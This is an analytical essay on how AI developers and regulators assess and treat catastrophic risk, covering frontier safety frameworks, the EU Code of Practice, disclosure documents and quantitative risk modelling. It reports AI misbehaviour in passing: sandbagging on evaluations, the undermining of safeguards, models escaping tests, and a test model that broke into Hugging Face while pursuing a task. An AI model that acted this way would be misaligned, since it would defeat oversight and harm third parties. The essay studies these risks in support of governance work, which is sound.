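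The first commitment will seldom bind Anthropic. In a November 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up. Amodei also called for legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the rule that Anthropic dropped as its own commitment, and it fits the company's argument that the rule only works if everyone has to follow it.

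### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's announcement of this version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a model at the Critical level could open up unprecedented ones.

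OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, because such a model could do severe harm before release if someone stole it or it escaped from a test. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate at that level.

OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring risks to be measurable can leave important ones untracked. OpenAI puts sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests, and the undermining of safeguards in its "research categories", along with other capabilities that do not yet meet all five criteria. Results in these categories do not trigger High or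 Critical safeguards, even though sandbagging could make a model's results in the tracked categories worthless.

The framework leaves room for judgement mainly in its requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because two reviewers could agree that a filter stops 95 per cent of attacks and still disagree about whether that is sufficient.

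Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes an allowance for competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

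OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely set in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations.

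Of the three companies, Google DeepMind has the most explicit safety margin. Its "early warning" evaluations have an alert threshold below the critical level, which gives it time to prepare. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not reached the critical level. The company then sped up its work on mitigations, because a later revision of the model might reach that level within months.

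When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, before an external launch. For some risks, it also does this before using a model widely inside the company. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments consider a model's capabilities as a whole and include explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it introduced Tracked Capability Levels alongside the critical ones in some domains.

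At Google DeepMind, much of the judgement goes into deciding whether a model meets a threshold's definition. In version 3.0 of its framework, a model reached the first level for weapons of mass destruction if it helped actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This definition is closer to a measure of risk than the other companies' thresholds are. But expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, and Google DeepMind has to estimate both because testing the model does not reveal them. A critique of the current version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

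### The loop in the EU Code of Practice

All three frameworks are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate that risk. The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's existing practices match the Code and California's law on frontier AI.

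Under the Safety and Security chapter, a company first identifies systemic risks and develops scenarios for them. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then analyses each risk with five kinds of evidence:

- information that does not depend on the model, such as research, forecasts and past incidents (Measure 3.1)
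- evaluations of the model's capabilities, propensities and effects (3.2)
- risk modelling, which traces how the model could lead to the harm in each scenario (3.3)
- an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words (3.4)
- monitoring of the model once it is on the market (3.5)

Model evaluations are one of the five measures. A company that reported a benchmark score and compared it with a threshold would meet part of Measure 3.2 but would still have to estimate the risk.

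Measure 4.1 then requires acceptance criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company defines measurable tiers in its framework. It must define them in terms of capabilities, but may add propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Without a higher tier, the scale could give no further warning. The company must also explain why its proposed use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

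The company must include a safety margin when it applies these criteria. Measure 4.1 sets no figure for the margin, but requires it to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, errors in the assessment such as weak elicitation, and safeguards that fail because somebody circumvents or disables them. Anthropic's old buffer mainly covered the first. The imaginary developer's margin of three stages covered the first two, but did not allow for somebody bypassing a filter.

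If the risk is acceptable, the company may proceed. Otherwise, Measure 4.2 requires it to act before going further, for instance by adding mitigations, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then to identify, analyse and judge the risks again, repeating the process until the risk is acceptable. This process is similar to ISO's, except that signatories have less freedom to go ahead with a risk that fails their own criteria.

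Appendix 3 sets standards for the evaluations. Results should be sound within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Testers should elicit capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse the model could, and should guard against the model deceiving them. They should also test how well mitigations work, including under attack. The company must give its testers enough time, computing power and access to the model, and must normally use independent evaluators as well. It may do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

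The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is less clear how strictly the Commission will interpret the Code, since the companies write their own tiers, and the tiers and the margin only have to be "appropriate".

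### ChatGPT agent: treatment before proof

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. In its system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for the High capability level. It treated the model as High as a precaution and applied the safeguards for that level. These included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automated monitors that checked conversations about biology, and bans for users who broke the rules.

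Applying safeguards can be reasonable even if the model is probably not dangerous. Suppose the safeguards do harm C, through lost revenue and unanswered legitimate biology questions, and would prevent harm D if the model were dangerous. On average, they are worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is greater than C/D. If D is a hundred times C, a probability of just over 1 per cent is enough.

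The same reasoning explains why developers find it easier to add a filter than to stop training. Halting development costs far more than adding a filter, so C is larger and the developer will want stronger evidence of danger. A policy that requires drastic treatment at a threshold therefore gives the developer a reason to demand strong evidence that a model has reached it.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

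OpenAI faced a similar but more expensive decision in August 2026 about a model called Astra. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. The company was still testing it.

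OpenAI nevertheless began treating the risk. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the weights and added monitoring. It also paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August and would stay on hold until OpenAI had moved them to the new controls. By then OpenAI had a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

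OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The treatments dealt with different parts of the risk. Isolation and better security made Astra less likely to escape or be stolen, and the access limits made it harder for customers to misuse. Pausing non-compliant work avoided some risk altogether, at least for a while.

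The test results put Astra in a category but did not determine which of these measures OpenAI should take or how strong each had to be. The framework tells OpenAI to halt development at Critical only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation, which shows that it considered its new controls adequate. That judgement mattered at least as much as the designation, and whether it was right depends on how well the controls work against determined attackers.

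### Claude Opus 5.5: between two thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for the first two thresholds in the table above, which cover known and novel chemical or biological weapons respectively. Anthropic therefore needed at least the existing level of protection for known weapons. If the model had reached CB-2, Anthropic would have had to extend protections to more kinds of use and prepare recommendations for policymakers on the most worrying threats.

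A model found to be below CB-2 could still help with developing novel weapons. Under the current wording, a model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare expertise that is the main barrier to developing such a weapon. With the model, a well-resourced team would have to be able to do what it could otherwise do only by recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of how many there are). A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing such a specialist would still be below CB-2.

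Such a threshold is also hard to test. Testers cannot run a realistic trial in which teams try to develop a new weapon, and there are few specialists to compare the model with, so they have to infer the answer from safer tasks and expert opinion. Because this leaves uncertainty, the burden of proof matters a great deal. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could no longer rule out Critical. A developer that waits until it concludes that a model has reached a threshold would provide less protection under the same uncertainty.

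Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026, four months before it released Opus 5.5, to make the threshold match the threat more closely. The new wording may well be better, but when a developer redefines a threshold that its models are approaching, outsiders need to see how the models would have done under the old definition.

### Capability is not risk

The main objection to capability thresholds is that a capability is a source of risk rather than the risk itself. Touzet and colleagues make the same objection to capability scores in general.

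A dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research illustrates the difference. One way to reach it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because AI does more of the research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold by July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from them was low.

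METR could not determine by measurement whether the July models had crossed the threshold. It estimated that scores on a capability index had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

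On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. But Zinner notes that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check its conclusion.

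Models can also do harm without reaching the top threshold. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was not Astra, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical. The model was evidently capable of the attack, but it did harm because it attacked a real company while trying to complete a task. A threshold that describes how much a model could help an attacker gives little warning of such behavior.

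Developers still have practical reasons to use capability thresholds. They can test a capability before release, when there is no record of harm from which to estimate a risk. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can be measured, and Anthropic tests automated research only in the field of AI, partly because that field is easier to assess than others. Thresholds can also give early warning. As Zinner explains, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened, so a developer that waits for proof may act too late.

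These are good reasons to use a threshold as an alarm that prompts further tests and stronger safeguards. They give less support for treating it as a limit on acceptable risk, because risk also depends on the model's propensities and safeguards.

A threshold works less well, even as an alarm, once models come close to it. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said that quick tests could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but could not show that it was high either. Longer studies take so long that developers may release more capable models before the results arrive. In February 2026 Anthropic also said that ruling out its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

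Anthropic has since extended this approach with an argument about misaligned models that does not depend on a single threshold. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. This argument comes much closer to assessing risk than a capability score does, but the second claim depends on measuring what a model tends to do, which is harder than measuring what it can do.

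## What is written down, and does it connect risks to treatments?

Outsiders can judge an argument like the one in Anthropic's August report only from what the company writes down. A good record lets them pick a risk and see how the company measured it, what it did about it and how much risk remains. The imaginary bank's register had a row for each of these. Published documents about AI risk are far longer, but many leave out at least one of the three.

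### The main documents

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it has to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Any organisation | Its own managers | Up to the organisation; usually each risk with its assessment and treatment |
| Statement of applicability | An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 | Its managers and the auditors who certify it | The necessary controls, with reasons for including or excluding each control |
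| System card | A developer that releases a model | The public | Largely up to the developer; usually test results and safeguards |
| Risk Report | Anthropic | The public, apart from redacted passages | The level of catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models, given their capabilities and its safeguards |
| Model Report | A developer that follows the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter | The European Commission's AI Office | The reasons why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with the evidence |
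| Hiroshima report | Any organisation that volunteers | The public | Answers to a questionnaire about risk management |

A risk register is organised by risk, while a statement of applicability is organised by control. The bank could justify human review in its statement by citing a legal duty, in which case a reader would need the register to learn which risk the review reduces and by how much. Organisations rarely publish either document.

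System cards are public, but developers differ in what they promise to put in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results for each capability category it tracks and its reasons for releasing a major model. Google DeepMind's framework made no such commitment, although the company publishes model cards. xAI released Grok 4 without a card, though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

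In the system card for ChatGPT agent, a reader can follow the biological risk from inconclusive test evidence to precautionary safeguards, but the last step is a judgement that these safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept. Without that probability, nobody can compare the residual risk with a tolerance.

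Anthropic organises its Risk Reports around risks, which makes each risk easier to trace to its mitigations. It published the first in February 2026 under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and assessed the catastrophic risk from its systems by considering their capabilities together with its measures for reducing the risk. The August report covers capabilities, behaviours, mitigations and the overall level of risk, divided by type of risk, threat model and AI model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Readers can't fully follow a risk where Anthropic has redacted the evidence. The August report also covers only the period up to 15 July. Mowshowitz thinks a gap of up to a month would have been fine a year earlier but is now quite long.

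### The EU Model Report

The most demanding of these documents is the Model Report, which Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Suppose a developer has identified the risk that criminals will use its model to attack a water company. Its Model Report has to include:

- the results of its risk modelling and its estimate of the risk
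- all relevant test results, with an explanation of how it ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's capabilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards, how they meet the Code's requirements and what their limitations are
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the fully elicited model

The comparison is the closest match to the bank's error rates before and after human review. However, the developer may express both risks in words, so the result could be as vague as "moderate" before and "low" after.

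The developer must also justify why the risk is acceptable, describe its safety margin and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the water company, one condition might be that criminals find a reliable way round the filter, in which case the developer must update the report. This requirement is useful because the developer has to write down in advance what would change its mind. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report every six months even if no such condition occurs.

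The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it supplies its justification straight away. The report is the best record of how risks connect to treatments, but the public sees at most a summary. Signatories must publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive details.

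### The Hiroshima reports

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, produced a voluntary framework that any organisation can use to report how it manages AI risks. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the framework, which launched in February 2025. In the first round, 24 organisations submitted reports. According to *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), reviewers found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and difficult to compare or verify.

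Version 2.0, released in May 2026, replaces open questions with structured ones and has separate questions for model developers, application providers and deployers. It also covers AI agents and systemic risks, and invites organisations to describe contexts in which their systems could pose intolerable risk.

These changes should make the reports easier to compare. But the questionnaire still does not ask which AI risks an organisation faces or which mitigations address each one. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a company could describe its risk management process in full without naming any risks. The companies also vouch for the accuracy of their own answers.

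### What the largest companies publish

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues also examined what large companies disclose about AI risk in general. They sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for passages about AI. A language model compared the passages with a list of 24 risks, and human reviewers then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk.

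Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 54 to 70 per cent. Forty-one of the top 100 acknowledged discrimination, 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, and only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against their designers' or users' goals. Those two companies were among the 13 in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 of which acknowledged discrimination.

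The researchers intended to link every mitigation to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely described their mitigations in enough detail. The researchers therefore report only that 71 of the top 100 companies mentioned any mitigation. Only 68 of the 100 acknowledged a risk, so at least three mentioned a mitigation without acknowledging any risk.

These figures cover only what companies publish, and their practice could be better or worse. A company counts as acknowledging the risk of discrimination if its annual report includes a stock sentence about it, but not if it records the risk only in a private register, even an excellent one. To reduce errors, the researchers emailed companies to invite corrections or additional documents. Of the 173 companies that received the email, 16 responded.

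The low figure for misalignment needs particularly careful interpretation because the study excluded model cards, where a developer is most likely to discuss the subject. The study also covered only listed companies, which left out OpenAI and Anthropic.

Annual reports made up 41 per cent of the collection, and companies write them mainly to tell investors about risks to the business. This focus on the organisation, which ISO 31000 shares, may help explain why none of the top 100 companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power in the hands of those who control it. Experts in a companion survey rated that risk among the most severe. Across the whole list of risks, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

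### How SaferAI scored the frontier frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere had the lowest at 8. The median was 18. A developer that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54, so most developers could improve a lot by copying their rivals.

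Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on identifying previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. The median score for mitigations against loss of control was 6 per cent, the lowest for any type of mitigation. Frameworks tended to describe research that might one day produce such mitigations.

SaferAI's criteria also cover whether a framework connects risks to treatments. They call for measurable proxies for the size of a risk (a risk indicator) and for how well a safeguard works (a control indicator). For example, a framework might state that once a model completes seven stages of a practice cyberattack, jailbreaks must succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. The developer should then explain why keeping jailbreaks below that rate keeps the residual risk within its tolerance.

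No developer scored above 50 per cent for that explanation, and half scored 10 per cent or less. None scored above 10 per cent for numerical limits on safeguards against misuse. The frameworks are somewhat better at describing the capability that should cause concern, so a reader can often find out when a developer will strengthen its safeguards, but not how strong they must be.

The scores measure written commitments against a benchmark, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a developer does 18 per cent of what it should. A developer gets credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, and gets none for good practices that its framework omits. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They based it on an earlier proposal, co-written by three of them, that adapted practices from industries such as aviation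 and nuclear power.

Small differences between companies' scores deserve little weight. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of the third-placed company, G42. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, a version it has since replaced.

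What a developer puts in its framework still matters, because outsiders cannot hold it to a practice it never promised. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives developers a reason to promise less. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it changed several commitments from "would" to "may". Google DeepMind replaced a list of the information it would monitor after release with the phrase "post-market monitoring". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes. The EU's Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a company has updated its framework, which should make it harder for companies to weaken their frameworks quietly.

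### What the published guidance offers

Some published guidance helps companies connect mitigations to risks. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 well-known documents, including guidance from NIST and a draft of the EU's Code. Seven of the documents explicitly matched mitigations to risks, two did so implicitly, and four did not. About two thirds of the mitigations came from the seven documents with explicit matches. Even so, the researchers found that many mitigations did not specify a risk, which makes them harder to choose and evaluate.

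They also found that testing and auditing was the most common type of mitigation, with 127 entries. Only nine entries concerned methods for aligning models with human values and intentions. Counting tests as mitigations blurs the distinction between measuring a risk and treating it, because a test lowers a risk only if somebody acts on the result, for instance by adding a filter or delaying a release. A company that lists "red teaming" (attempts to make its model misbehave) as a mitigation has described a measurement, and a reader still needs to know what the company did with the results.

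The count of 831 depends on how many ideas these documents contain and how finely their authors divided them. It does not measure how many mitigations companies use or how well those mitigations work. The researchers chose prominent documents instead of searching systematically, and they did not assess effectiveness or cost.

### Who checks the record

Under the EU's Code, developers normally need independent evaluators. In the Model Report, the developer must explain why it chose them and what access and resources they had, or justify doing without them. The developer must also supply any available reports from these evaluators, who decide whether to publish their findings, subject to confidentiality agreements. This control matters because, in SaferAI's study, all twelve developers scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

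The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample of a model's inputs and outputs, which lets it check a developer's summary against the underlying evidence. Developers must also assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own frameworks, and record any failures to do so.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust did not request a review of the August report. He recommends that it request one next time.

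An outside reviewer can find gaps in a developer's risk argument, as METR did with Anthropic's February report. Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had seen non-public material, which ordinary readers could not use to check the argument. In May, METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

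Some audits are less thorough. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers checked roughly once a year whether the company had followed its procedures, but did not assess the outcomes. A company could pass such an audit with a filter that does not work, as long as it had tested and approved the filter as the procedures required.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, too late for the models that developers are releasing now. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which can help a developer find an auditor, but the audit's value still depends on its scope.

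Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies are to police themselves (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so ignoring it would not break the law.

Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. With enough access, embedded evaluators could follow a risk from the raw test results to the safeguard and check whether the safeguard works, which readers of a system card cannot do. The public will benefit much less if the evaluators need the company's permission to publish their findings.

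## Can the risk itself be put into numbers?

Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. To estimate risk from this score, an assessor needs the three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's definition: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario might be that criminals use the model to lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. Its likelihood depends on how many criminals try and how often they succeed, and its consequences depend on what an attack costs the company. The score is evidence mainly about how often the criminals succeed.

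A developer that measures only capability can decide when to add a safeguard, but it can't tell how much risk the safeguard removes or whether that is enough. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give this as a main reason for estimating risk directly. Murray and several of his co-authors work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the developers' frameworks. Another reason is that a numerical forecast is much easier to refute than a forecast of a "significant" increase. If an assessor predicts that AI will increase ransomware damage tenfold and recorded damage barely changes, the estimate is wrong.

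In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's researchers take nuclear power as their model and recount its history. Until the 1960s, regulators argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were unlikely enough, which meant estimating their probability. When the first big study began, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study was intensely criticised when it came out in 1975, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of its findings four years later. But it found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such events.

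### From a risk tolerance to paired thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes how a developer could work backwards from a risk tolerance. SaferAI later based its scoring criteria on this proposal.

The developer first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and an amount of harm per year. Where the harm is hard to quantify, it can describe a scenario and limit its probability, for example to a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation, but want developers to state their own until then.

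The developer then translates the tolerance into two thresholds, one for a risk indicator and one for a control indicator, the two kinds of proxy in SaferAI's scoring criteria. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its threshold too. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, must be protected against theft to a specified level, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent.

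Any two of risk tolerance, model capability and safeguard strength determine the third. A developer with a fixed tolerance can work out how strong its safeguards must be for a very capable model, or how capable a model it may build if its safeguards are weak. Campos and colleagues expect the second case to be common, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. If the developer can't reach the required control threshold, it must pause development until it can.

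Unlike a capability threshold, this requires the developer to put a figure on the safeguard too. Not every framework has a figure even for the capability. Stelling and colleagues describe one that lists benchmarks a developer could use as risk indicators but doesn't specify which scores should cause concern.

Control indicators exist for containment, such as security against theft, and for deployment, such as the number of jailbreaks per month. Campos and colleagues also want indicators for "assurance processes", which would provide positive evidence that a dangerously capable model won't cause harm. They acknowledge that by early 2025 nobody had demonstrated such a process with a high level of assurance for large language models, and that it is still difficult to establish numerical links between capabilities and risks. Without those links, the 60 per cent in their example is a guess.

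### Building an estimate from steps

SaferAI's method for establishing the links appeared in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the risk of deliberate misuse as follows:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The method has six steps. Assessors choose scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose risk indicators, estimate how AI changes each part, and combine the estimates.

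The choice of scenarios matters because there are so many. For cybersecurity, the researchers list types of attacker, target and attack that combine into 560 possible scenarios. They keep the ones that are plausible, have been common in the past or are likely to change a lot because of AI.

Take an invented ransomware scenario in which criminals make 1,000 attempts a year against small companies. To succeed, they have to complete three steps:

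| Step | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 40% | 60% |
| Avoid detection | 25% | 25% |
| Lock the files and the backups | 20% | 40% |
| Whole attack | 2% | 6% |

The last row is the product of the other three. This is correct only if each figure is the chance of completing a step given that the criminals have completed the previous ones. The table also helps in choosing a treatment. The model doesn't help criminals avoid detection, so better detection would work equally well against those who use the model and those who don't.

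The figures without the model come from incident reports, case studies and other statistics, and an expert reviews them. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data.

The figures with the model are harder to obtain because nobody has observed how a future model will affect crime. The researchers therefore ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to complete this step if a given benchmark task is the hardest one the model can reliably solve. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. An assessor can then look up the estimate for any model from its benchmark results.

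Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again. This is a form of Delphi study, a method for collecting expert judgements in rounds.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each part of the scenario from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Because each run uses only one expert's ranges, a pessimist's estimates for several parts are multiplied together and can produce a very high total. The result is a range of possible harms, which can be used to make statements such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion".

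### When the decision turns on the safeguard

In the invented scenario, 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed without the model and 60 succeed with it, so the model adds 40 successful attacks a year. If a safeguard stops the model from helping in 80 per cent of attempts, the model adds only 8. If the safeguard works in only 60 per cent of attempts, the model adds 16. A developer that tolerates up to 10 additional successes a year can release the model in the first case but not in the second, although the model is equally capable in both.

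The safeguard has to stop at least 75 per cent of attempts, which is a control threshold in Campos and colleagues' sense. A small test may not show whether it does. If testers try to get the model's help 50 times and the safeguard stops them 40 times, the 95 per cent interval for the share it stops runs from 67 to 89 per cent. That corresponds to about 4 to 13 additional successes.

The threshold also depends on the estimate of 6 per cent. A safeguard that stops 67 per cent is enough if the true success rate with the model is 5 per cent, but it has to stop 83 per cent if the true rate is 8 per cent.

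Whether the model attracts new criminals matters even more. Suppose attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,500 because people hear that AI makes ransomware easy. With the 80 per cent safeguard, the model would then add 22 successful attacks, more than twice the tolerance. Even a perfect safeguard would leave 10, because the 500 extra attempts succeed 2 per cent of the time without any help. To reduce those 10, the developer would have to discourage people from trying, perhaps by publicising that it bans and reports them, or help companies defend themselves. This is a good reason to estimate the number of attempts separately from the chance of success.

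### What the applications found

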